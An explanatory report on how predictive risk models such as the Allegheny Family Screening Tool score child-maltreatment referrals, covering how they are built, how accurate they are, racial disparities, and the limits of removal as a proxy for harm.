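# Predictive risk models in child-protection screening: how they work, how accurate they are and what limits them

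## What decision do these tools inform, and what kinds of tool are there?

Child-protection agencies are public bodies that respond to suspicions that a parent or carer is directly harming a child (abuse) or failing to keep the child out of danger or meet the child's medical and other basic needs (neglect). In the United States, these agencies are run by states or counties and receive far more reports than they investigate. Some now give the staff who choose among the reports a score from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past administrative records to estimate how likely a defined outcome is for a given child. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, published by the county's Department of Human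 Services (DHS), the AFST was the first tool of its kind in child welfare and is meant to support staff judgement without replacing it.

### From the call to the decision

A referral is a report of suspected abuse or neglect. It usually comes by telephone and may name several children. For example, a teacher might call the county hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. Teachers, doctors and police officers are mandated reporters, which means the law requires them to report such suspicions. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe how referrals are handled in a Colorado county where they ran a randomised trial of a predictive risk model. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. Most referrals then go to a team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, which meets the following weekday morning. One member looks up records while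 another types notes into a shared document about the allegation, the family's history with the agency, any contact with the criminal justice system and anything earlier investigators learned. The team then either screens the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. It screens in about 30 percent.

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched teams of screeners in a Colorado county work through referrals without a model. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each referral, mostly going over the details of the case, and made the decision after one to two minutes of discussion. They weighed signs of danger, such as a very young child or an adult with a criminal record, against signs of protection, such as a trusted adult in the child's life or a mother taking steps to separate an aggressive partner from her children. A supervisor skipped the team meeting and sent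 an investigator at once only if a child seemed to be in serious and immediate danger.

At this point nobody from the agency has visited the home about the new allegation. Screeners have one caller's account, which may be vague or mistaken, and whatever is in the agency's databases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that Allegheny County's databases hold hundreds of data elements on the children and adults in a referral, covering demographics, earlier child-welfare involvement and criminal history, and that it is hard for a worker to use them systematically in every case. A risk score condenses those records into one number without adding new facts about the family.

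If the team screens the teacher's referral in, an investigator visits the home and talks to the child, the adults under suspicion and the person who made the report. Within 60 days the investigator completes forms on the child's safety and future risk and decides whether to substantiate the allegation, which means recording a finding that maltreatment occurred. The investigator may also recommend voluntary services, require services or, in extreme cases, begin a removal, which takes the child from home into foster care or another placement. Services do not depend strictly on a finding, and many states also run an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers help without ruling on the allegation. If the team screens the referral out, the agency may still send a family visitor or offer light voluntary help. Otherwise the agency does not contact the family, which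 often never learns of the report.

Zytek and colleagues write that a wrong screen-out can prolong a child's suffering and in rare cases ends in death, while a needless investigation can distress parents and children for a long time and damage the parents' work and standing. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier referral that the agency did not investigate. They read this as a sign that agencies send investigators to the wrong families. The finding is suggestive at most, because the earlier referral may have concerned something minor or come before the maltreatment happened.

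### How many families this touches

The latest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, the annual federal count, came out in January 2026 and covers the year to September 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentator's analysis of that edition, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals, or 59.3 per 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. The total is an estimate because several states, including Pennsylvania, do not supply complete figures on the referrals they screen out. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives a lower total of 4,087,496 for the same year, probably because it leaves out the federal estimate for those states.

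Fewer children reach each later stage. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in fiscal year 2024, agencies classed 15.8 percent (532,228) as victims of abuse or neglect. For 56.2 percent, agencies investigated but did not substantiate the allegations. Child Trends (2026), a research organisation, counted 167,730 children entering foster care that year.

Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 37 percent of American children are the subject of a child-protection investigation before they turn 18 (cited in Grimon and Mills). That share may be lower for children born now, because the annual rate of investigations and alternative responses fell from 47.8 per 1,000 children in 2018 to 40.6 in 2024.

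Local rates differ widely from the national averages. Los Angeles County screened in about 30,000 of the roughly 50,000 calls it took in 2025, according to the *LA County Risk Stratification Model* (2026) from its Department of Children and Family Services (LA DCFS). That is twice the rate of the Colorado trial county. The number of children whom states find to be victims ranges from 1.2 per 1,000 in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine. Child Welfare Monitor argues, plausibly, that a gap this large reflects definitions, standards of proof and screening policy as well as what happens to children. Those policies therefore also influence any model trained on such records.

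### Pennsylvania's two tracks

In Pennsylvania, state staff sort referrals into two tracks before a county screener makes any choice. Referrals that allege abuse as state law defines it go on the Child Protective Services (CPS) track, and those that raise other concerns about a child's care go on the General Protective Services (GPS) track. (Elsewhere in the country, "CPS" usually means the whole agency.) The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* lists homelessness, inadequate supervision, domestic violence, a carer's drug use or mental illness, and a family's inability to provide basic necessities among GPS concerns.

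Counties must investigate every CPS referral, so screeners have a choice only with GPS referrals. The AFST software calculates scores for both tracks, but screeners use the scores only for GPS decisions. Evidence about the AFST therefore mostly concerns neglect and related worries, and is little help in judging how well a score would sort allegations of serious physical or sexual abuse.

GPS is much the larger track, with 176,496 reports statewide in 2024 against 41,070 for CPS. Child Welfare Monitor points out that the federal data leave out GPS reports. Reports of suspected abuse (CPS) fell slightly to 39,486 in 2025, and investigators substantiated 11.6 percent of them, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest description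 for Allegheny County. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that built the AFST. The paper analyses 93,650 referrals from 2010 to 2019, of which 85 percent were GPS. That share is somewhat too high because the county had erased its CPS records from before 2015. Screeners screened in 44 percent of the GPS referrals.

Removal followed about equally often on the two legal tracks. Within three months, at least one child had been removed in 5.4 percent of GPS referrals and 5.3 percent of CPS referrals, even though the county investigated fewer than half of the GPS referrals and practically all of the CPS referrals. The same figures imply that a removal followed within three months in roughly 2 percent of the GPS referrals that screeners screened out, presumably after somebody called again.

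The AFST changed one step of this process. The screener still reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool and sees the highest score for any child in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20. Under a high-risk protocol, referrals with the highest scores go to investigation unless a supervisor overrides that default. Investigators and later caseworkers do not see the score.

### Judgement, point systems and predictive models

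Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners relied on professional judgement alone. The county gave them access to its data warehouse and expected them to consult it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and that the county could not check whether they had looked. Screeners also didn't learn what later happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve with practice. However, a person can respond to things that aren't in any database, such as a caller's hesitation or a grandmother who has just moved in.

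Agencies have long tried to structure workers' judgement to make it more uniform. Under Pennsylvania's rules, county workers rate each factor on a list as no, low, moderate or high risk and document their reasons, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*. The worker still decides what the ratings mean overall.

An actuarial instrument takes over that last step. It is a short questionnaire with fixed points for each answer. A worker fills it in and adds up the points, and the total determines the risk level. A hypothetical form might give two points for an earlier investigation and one for a child under two, with any total above four rated "high". The designers choose the questions and points from statistical associations in past cases, as an insurer sets a premium. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child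 Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to early forecasts of reoffending among prisoners released in Illinois, and notes that the most widely used child-welfare tools are still simple point systems with a handful of factors.

The most frequently mentioned tool is Structured Decision Making, a set of instruments for several decisions from the Wisconsin-based organisation Evident Change. West Virginia, which is replacing it in 2026, used it to assess risk, safety and need, according to The Inter-Mountain's *Lawmakers Briefed on New SAFE Child Welfare Case System* (2026). Its risk assessment is actuarial, while its hotline tool is closer to a checklist and mainly helps a worker establish whether a call meets the agency's criteria for a response. Kentucky uses the hotline tool. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child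 Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, describes a sequence of pre-screening, allegations, a preliminary decision, consultation and a final decision. It lists a failure to link repeated reports among the common criticisms of the state's intake process.

A predictive risk model uses the same actuarial idea, but with many more factors, and nobody fills in a form. Software draws the factors from existing government records. The model in the Colorado trial uses only child-welfare history, while Allegheny's also uses court, jail and other county data. Cheng and colleagues note that automatic data entry removes one source of inconsistency, because two workers can answer the same question about the same family differently. They also identify a risk that an error in the data or the code will affect every family in the same way and may go unnoticed for a long time.

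Most American agencies still use manual tools, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). The brief describes those tools as slow, open to human error and minimally accurate. It argues for replacing them, so its claim about accuracy needs checking against measurements.

In December 2025, StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* counted only a handful of agencies using them. Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that favours the models, lists Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado, the state of Idaho, and Los Angeles County. Los Angeles uses its model to help supervisors oversee investigations already under way, not to choose which calls to investigate.

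### The measures of accuracy

Comparing a score with judgement or with a point system requires standard measures. As an invented example, a tool might screen 100 referrals and flag some of them as high risk for an outcome such as the child's removal from home within two years.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
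| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs (here 10 of 100, or 10 percent). Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flags (6 of 10, or 60 percent). The 4 it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the tool flags (18 of 90, or 20 percent). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs (6 of 24, or 25 percent).

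The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. In this example the false positive rate is 20 percent, but three flags in four are wrong because cases without the outcome far outnumber cases with it. The share of wrong flags grows as the outcome becomes rarer. If the outcome occurred in only 20 of 1,000 referrals, a tool with the same 60 percent sensitivity and 20 percent false positive rate would flag 12 of those 20 and 196 of the other 980, so its positive predictive value would be about 6 percent. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading for the same reason. The tool in the table classifies 78 of 100 cases correctly, while a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 90 correctly but find no child at risk.

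All these figures except the base rate depend on where the agency sets the line for a flag. A lower line flags more of the cases with the outcome and more of those without it. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the line, because it measures how well the scores rank cases. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it. The 10 cases with the outcome and the 90 without it make 900 pairs. If the case with the outcome has the higher score in 675 of them, the AUC is 675 ÷ 900, or 0.75. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

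Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If the model gave the 24 flagged referrals an average probability of 25 percent, it was well calibrated for them, since the outcome followed in 6. If it had given them 50 percent, it would have doubled the true risk, but the AUC could be the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model can also be calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. For example, the flagged referrals might include 12 from the city and 12 from the countryside, all with a predicted probability of 25 percent. If the outcome followed in 5 of the city cases and 1 of the rural ones, the average would be right, but the model would have understated the risk for the city families and overstated it threefold for the rural families.

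## How is a predictive risk model built and turned into a score?

Developers build a predictive risk model from past referrals whose outcomes they already know. For each referral, they assemble what government records showed about the family on the day of the call. They then calculate how much weight to give each piece of information to best predict the outcome, and software applies those weights to new referrals. The second version of the AFST, which replaced the original at the end of 2018, is a useful example because Allegheny County DHS's April 2019 methodology report describes nearly every step. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built both versions.

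### The outcome

Version 1 combined two models. One estimated the chance of a child's removal within two years if the agency screened the referral in. The other estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if the agency screened it out. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral.

The developers dropped the re-referral model from Version 2. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which the same complaint reached the hotline repeatedly. Racial disproportion is also greater at referral than at any later stage, so a model of future referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners also found that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to warrant investigation. Like Version 2, later versions have predicted only removal, according to the county's research brief *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive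 Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

The model predicts only court-ordered removals within two years of the referral. For Version 1, the developers also considered deaths and near-deaths, which were too rare in a single county to model, and findings of maltreatment, which do not have a very meaningful definition on the GPS track. Removal is a proxy for harm, although the county's public web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

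### From referrals to rows of data

Each row of the model's data represents a child-referral, meaning one child on one referral. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the example of a referral received on 1 July 2013 that names two children. That referral becomes two rows, while a child who is the subject of three referrals appears in three rows. Each row contains the information on record at the referral date about the child and the other people on the referral, with separate counts for the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. It also records whether the child was removed from home within the next two years.

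Version 2 started from 82,211 child-referrals, covering 46,507 different children, from April 2010 to July 2014. The county's current case-management system dates from 2008, so April 2010 is about the earliest month for which the developers could look back a full 548 days. They tracked outcomes until the end of July 2016, so even the latest referrals had two years of follow-up.

They then kept only the 45,801 child-referrals that screeners had screened in. The model is meant to estimate how likely a removal is if the agency investigates. A screened-out child's history can't show this, because the absence of a removal may only mean that nobody visited the home. However, the county calculates scores for new referrals of every kind, including the kind that screeners used to screen out, and the model was not trained on any of those.

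### The candidate variables

For each row, the developers calculated 451 variables that might help to predict removal. These came from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records, along with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood. (Behavioural health covers mental-health and addiction services.)

There are so many variables partly because the developers coded the same fact in several ways. They calculated variables separately for the child being scored, other alleged victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators, and over several periods. A parent's time in the county jail, for example, appears as the number of months in the past year, the number in the past three years, and the percentage of months in each period. If a record was missing, the developers set the variable to zero. For many kinds of record, they also added a variable that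 marks the gap, so that the model could distinguish "none" from "unknown".

Some data sources changed between Version 1 and Version 2 for practical reasons. The developers dropped public-benefit records because the live data no longer matched the older data used to build the model. They also removed most behavioural-health variables because diagnosis definitions had changed. They added birth records, which the county had only recently begun to receive.

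Version 1 left out the allegation itself, on the reasoning that the model was best at predicting long-term risk and the screener could judge the current complaint. Screeners wanted the allegation included, and the county "yielded" because including it gave screeners more confidence in the score. But a screener who hears an alarming allegation and then sees a high score may treat the two as independent warnings, even though the allegation contributed to the score.

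Race is not among the variables. Before Version 1, the county had decided that it could include race if doing so substantially improved accuracy, but including it did not. In the developers' tests, leaving race out reduced the share of Black children in the highest-risk group from 56 to 51 percent. But as the developers acknowledged, other variables, including criminal-justice history, are correlated with race, so omitting race does not make the score independent of it.

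### Finding the weights

The developers split the 45,801 child-referrals into a training set of 32,224, which they used to find the weights, and a test set of 13,577, which they held back to check the result. They put all the children on a referral into the same set. Siblings share parents and much of their recorded history, and they often have the same outcome, so testing a model on a child whose sibling was in the training set overstates the model's accuracy. Version 1 had separated some siblings, so its first published accuracy was too high.

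The model is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each variable *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented example, the constant is −3, and the model adds 0.6 if the child is under one year old, 0.3 for each referral in the past year, and 0.4 if a parent was recently in jail. For a baby with two referrals in the past year and a parent recently in jail, the total is −3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20 percent. Without the parent's time in jail, the total is −1.8 and the probability is about 14 percent.

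Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the logistic loss, a measure of error that rises steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. If a removal followed, the loss for that row is the negative logarithm of *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 90 percent and 2.3 when it is 10 percent. With 451 overlapping variables, however, the method gives almost all of them some weight and so fits patterns that arose in the training data by chance. When the developers tested it, it did clearly worse on the test set than the other methods.

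They chose LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a method that the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It adds a penalty for the size of the weights and makes the following total as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ) + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first part is the average logistic loss over the *n* child-referrals in the training set, where *y* is 1 if a removal followed and 0 if it did not. The second part is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights except the constant, multiplied by λ (lambda), which sets how severe the penalty is.

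This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Each additional unit of weight adds λ to the penalty, however large the weight already is, while the improvement in fit is greatest for the first small amount of weight and then declines. Suppose that λ is 0.01. If giving a variable a little weight reduces the average loss at a rate of only 0.006 per unit, the penalty rises faster than the loss falls, so the best weight is zero. If the initial rate is 0.03, the weight grows until the rate has fallen to 0.01. A penalty on the squares of the weights would leave almost every variable with a small weight, because the square of a very small weight is much smaller than the weight itself.

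The developers chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the training set at random into ten parts. For each value of λ they tried, they fitted the model on nine parts, measured the AUC on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, they then chose the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the highest, rather than the λ with the highest AUC. This favours a model with fewer variables when the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

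At that setting, 126 of the 451 variables kept a weight. They include:

- the child's age group, and whether several parents or alleged perpetrators appear on the referral
- the number of referrals about the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and whether the child was in foster care in the past 180 days
- the type of allegation, such as a carer's drug use, inadequate housing, sexual abuse or truancy
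- details from the child's birth record, such as the parents' ages, the mother's education, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the delivery
- a parent's months in the county jail, any history of juvenile probation, and the absence of any behavioural-health record
- whether the call came in the morning.

A variable on this list does not necessarily cause removals. The time of the call, for example, is there because it improved the prediction in the training data, possibly for a reason as indirect as which people tend to call in the morning. The list also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the score, because the county's report omits the weights, which the county supplies on request. A variable missing from the list may still be important, since LASSO may drop one of two variables that carry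 nearly the same information.

The developers chose the variables for Version 1 more crudely. They started with more than 800, fitted a regression, and dropped every variable whose t-ratio, a measure of how clearly a weight differs from zero, was below 1.6. They then fitted the model on 50 random samples and applied a second cut-off of 2.2, which left 112 variables across the two models. In a footnote they called these cut-offs "rather arbitrary". The ACLU argues that such a cut-off is in effect a policy decision, because it could determine whether a parent's diagnosis or use of public benefits affects the chance of an investigation. LASSO partly addresses this objection because a stated rule now sets the cut-off. But people still choose which records to offer the model, and the objection applies to that choice too.

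The developers also tested random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. These can capture combinations of circumstances that a simple sum misses, but they were about as accurate as LASSO here. The county chose LASSO largely because a list of weights is easier to install, check and correct than hundreds of trees, which matters in a system that draws on several changing databases.

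### From a probability to a score

AFST screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability. The software assigns the score by comparing the probability with those in the test data from 2010 to 2014. The developers ranked the test probabilities and divided them into twenty equal groups, so each score covers five percent of the child-referrals in the test data. If the baby in the invented example has a higher probability than 83 percent of those child-referrals, the baby's score is 17.

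A score is therefore a position in a ranking, so a 10 does not mean half the risk of a 20. A child who scores 20 has an estimated probability that would have been in the top five percent in the test data. About 55 percent of the children in the test data who scored 20 were removed within two years, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain or even very likely. The test data also stay fixed while families and records change, so more or fewer than five percent of today's children may score 20.

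The ranking also makes it hard to say how many points a given fact is worth. The ACLU examined a slightly updated form of Version 2 and found people whose records matched on every variable except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health history. Those with that history on the referral scored zero to three points higher. The difference varies because the same weight can move one child past several score boundaries and another past none.

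The screener must generate the score by clicking a button in the case-management system before completing the decision. The software recalculates a child's score as the underlying records change. The tool gives no score if the county has nothing beyond demographic details on anyone named in the referral, as was the case for about 10 percent of referrals in April 2017.

### Why the highest score counts

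The software scores every child on the referral, but the screener sees only the result for the child with the highest score. One reason is that the label "victim" is unreliable on the GPS track. If a parent is drinking heavily or the family has lost its home, all the children are affected, but the person entering the referral may label only one as the victim. Frontline staff told the developers that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, and that they had to assess every child regardless of the label. Another reason is that the decision to investigate applies to the whole household.

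These are good reasons for scoring every child, but they don't require the county to show only the highest score. It could have shown all the scores, or the alleged victim's score beside the highest. The ACLU objects that the county's method makes a family "risky by association", because one child's history determines how the tool presents the other children.

### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

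For some referrals, a notice replaces the number. The methodology report for Version 2 sets out three possibilities:

| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 18 to 20 | 10 or below | Any other combination of scores and ages |
| Ages | At least one child aged 16 or under | All children aged 12 or over | |
| What the screener sees | A high-risk notice | A low-risk notice recommending a screen-out | The score, on a bar from green to red |
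| Default | Screen in | Screen out | None |
| Share of referrals | 24 percent | 4 percent | 72 percent |

A supervisor who overrides the high-risk default must document the reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that a screener can depart from the low-risk protocol's recommendation without a supervisor's approval. The county's own documents differ on the age limit for the high-risk protocol, which is 16 or under in some and under 16 in others.

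The county chose the first version of the high-risk threshold to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The protocol now covers 24 percent of referrals, although only 15 percent of child-referrals in the test data score 18 to 20. The share of referrals is higher because one high-scoring child places the whole referral in the high-risk group.

The low-risk protocol at first required every child on a referral to be at least 12 years old, so a referral naming a toddler could not qualify even if every score was 1. In October 2019 the county extended it to referrals whose highest score was 12 or lower and whose youngest child was at least seven.

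A hypothetical family from the ACLU audit shows how the rules combine. A referral names three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The alleged victim is the 5-year-old. The tool uses the highest score, 18. Because that is above 17 and the referral includes a child young enough to meet the age condition, the high-risk protocol applies. The screener sees the notice without a number, and the referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default. The screen doesn't show that the high score belongs to the 15-year-old or that the alleged victim scored 5.

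If the tool used only the alleged victim's score, the screener would see a 5 and could decide either way. The low-risk protocol would not apply because two of the children are under 12. If the oldest child had scored one point lower, the screener would see a 17, and the default for the whole family would change to full discretion.

Such a wide gap between siblings is probably uncommon. The model uses information about everyone on the referral to score each child, and Grimon and Mills report that siblings' scores in the Colorado trial were usually highly correlated. But gaps can occur, for example when one child has a much longer history with the agency than the others.

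### The Colorado model

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the Auckland group that Vaithianathan led, also built the model that Grimon and Mills tested. It too uses LASSO to predict removal within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. The developers again considered random forests and XGBoost, but chose LASSO because it ran faster.

The developers trained the model on about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, drawn from the trial county and other counties in the state, about six times as many as in Allegheny's full data set. But the data covered fewer kinds of information. They included the household's past involvement with child welfare, limited case-management data from social services, and demographics other than race, ethnicity and disability, but no jail or birth records. According to the developers, most of the predictive power came from past child-welfare involvement.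 Grimon and Mills report that the model ranked children slightly better than Allegheny's did, so the larger sample seems to have made up for the narrower records.

The current allegation is not an input, because the state's servers do not receive the text of incoming referrals. The score summarises the past and the team judges what the caller has just reported, which is a clearer division of labour than in Allegheny. Training before the trial gave two examples of why neither the score nor the new allegation was enough alone. A child with no history might receive a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

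No score triggers a default in Colorado. Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores. The screen listed every child's score and displayed the highest most prominently. For the hypothetical family above, the team would have seen 5, 10 and 18, and could have screened the referral out without an override. The tool did not show why a score was high or low. The county has published the full list of candidate variables, but an agreement with the developers keeps secret which variables the model uses.

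Data systems can limit when a score is available. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier tool in another Colorado county, where the state system matched new referrals to existing records only overnight. A score was therefore not ready until the day after the call, too late for urgent cases. The county also tried showing the score before the team's discussion and after it. Showing it first could save time, but staff worried that a team that saw a high score would screen the referral in without further thought. The county decided to reveal the score only after the team had reached a decision, which the team could then reconsider.

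The trial county's screen also displayed the predicted probability of removal, which Allegheny's does not show. The probability was under 0.5 percent for a child with a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15, and 48 percent for a score of 20. It therefore rose by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by 34 points between 15 and 20. The workers knew that a one-point increase in the score did not always mean the same increase in risk, but as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, the workers discussed the score but never the probability.

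## Does the score predict harm to the child?

A score from the AFST or the Colorado model reflects the chance that the child will be removed from home, but screeners need to know whether somebody is hurting or neglecting the child or soon will. The score helps them only to the extent that removal is correlated with harm.

### Choosing a proxy outcome

No database records maltreatment itself. Most of it happens at home without an outside witness. Grimon and Mills note that many incidents never reach an agency and that children often recall them poorly. Developers therefore train their models to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded event that often follows maltreatment but also depends on other things.

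A re-referral shows that somebody was worried enough to call again, which depends partly on who sees the child. A seven-year-old with bruises sees a teacher every weekday, while a toddler with the same bruises may see nobody who is required to report them. A child with no new referral isn't necessarily safe either, because the family may have moved away. Re-referrals are also very common. In Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2014, 49 percent of children were referred again within two years, while 9 percent entered foster care or another placement.

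A confirmed finding shows that an investigator thought the evidence met the agency's definition of maltreatment, and only families the agency investigates can have one. Allegheny's developers ruled it out as the outcome to predict because it means so little on the General Protective Services (GPS) track, but it can work elsewhere. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein used confirmed findings to train a model on New Zealand children born in 2010 (*Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*).

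A removal shows that a caseworker thought the home too dangerous and that a judge agreed. According to Grimon and Mills, the Colorado developers chose removal because, although it involves some discretion, it is one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. But it misses a child whose abuser moves out or whose grandmother takes the child in informally. It may also include a child whose only carer has gone to jail.

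### What was wrong with re-referral

Allegheny's developers dropped the re-referral model from Version 2 partly because it could give high scores in custody disputes and overrepresented Black children. The model might still have identified some endangered children whom the removal model missed, so the developers compared both sets of scores with hospital records of injuries. Allegheny County DHS reports that the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores.

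The Colorado trial gives another reason to distrust re-referrals as a measure of harm. Giving screeners the tool reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries, but Grimon and Mills found no clear change in the number of re-referrals. Re-referrals from the police, whose reports investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from education staff rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, so they only weakly suggest that the number of re-referrals depends on who makes the report as well as on what is happening to the child.

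### Does a removal model only predict what the agency will do?

The main objection to using removal as the outcome is that removal is also an action by the agency. Caseworkers can see many of the same records that the model uses. Suppose they are quicker to seek removal when a parent has been in jail, even if the child is in no more danger than others. The model would learn to score those families high, and its predictions would come true. Testing the scores against later removals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same habit would affect those removals too. The developers accept that this concern is valid, and write in the Version 2 report that such a model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk.

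The developers replied with data from outside the agency. They had a third party match the county's referrals to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If the scores reflected only the agency's habits, high-scoring children should be no more likely than others to arrive at the hospital with injuries.

The first comparison, for Version 1, covered 64,371 children named in referrals, about a quarter of whom had visited the hospital. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 3.14 percent of children with a score of 20 had a visit for a physical assault, against 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1, a 17-fold difference. The difference was 21-fold for self-inflicted injuries among children aged 7 to 17 (0.65 against 0.03 percent), but only 1.4-fold for accidental falls (5.25 against 3.79 percent). This contrast is evidence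 that high-scoring children did not simply go to hospital more often for everything, because visits for falls should then have risen about as steeply as visits for assaults.

However, this comparison used the highest score each child had ever received and counted injuries from any time between 2002 and 2015. A doctor who treats an assaulted child may report the family, and that referral can raise the child's later scores. Some of the association may therefore exist because injuries led to higher scores.

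For Version 2, the developers repeated the analysis in four ways, two of which counted only injuries that came after the score. They also calculated odds ratios comparing hospital visits after high-risk referrals, which met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, with visits after other referrals. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10 percent of the other children later had an injury visit, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 percent of the high-risk children did. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no link.

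| Children | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide or self-harm | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

These results are evidence that the scores reflect more than the agency's habits. But the links are modest, and the link with abusive injury is weaker than with injuries in general.

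Every link between a high score and injury is also weaker for Black children. One possible reason is that Black families have longer agency records for the same conditions at home, so a larger share of high-scoring Black children are not in unusual danger. The hospital data can't confirm this. An odds ratio compares high-scoring children with other children of the same race, so it doesn't show whether a Black child or a white child with the same score is more likely to be injured.

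Childhood cancer served as a placebo test because maltreatment does not cause it. A link between cancer and the score would suggest that the score partly reflects something else, such as poor health or heavier use of this hospital. The odds ratio for cancer among all children was not statistically significant, and the county concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". The data do not support "only", because the interval for cancer extends to 1.61 and so includes a link as large as the one with abusive injury. Among non-Black children, the cancer link was significant and, at 1.68, slightly larger than the link with abusive injury. This could be chance, but it weakens the evidence for the group in which the score seemed to work best.

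In a later journal article, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared the 5 percent of children with the highest risk to the half with the lowest, among 47,305 children. The rate of hospital visits for any injury was 14.5 per 1,000 in the highest-risk group and 4.9 in the lowest. For abuse injuries the rates were 2.0 and 0.2, and for suicide and self-harm 1.0 and 0.1. They found no association between risk and cancer. The differences look much larger than the odds ratios above partly because the comparison leaves out the 45 percent of children in between.

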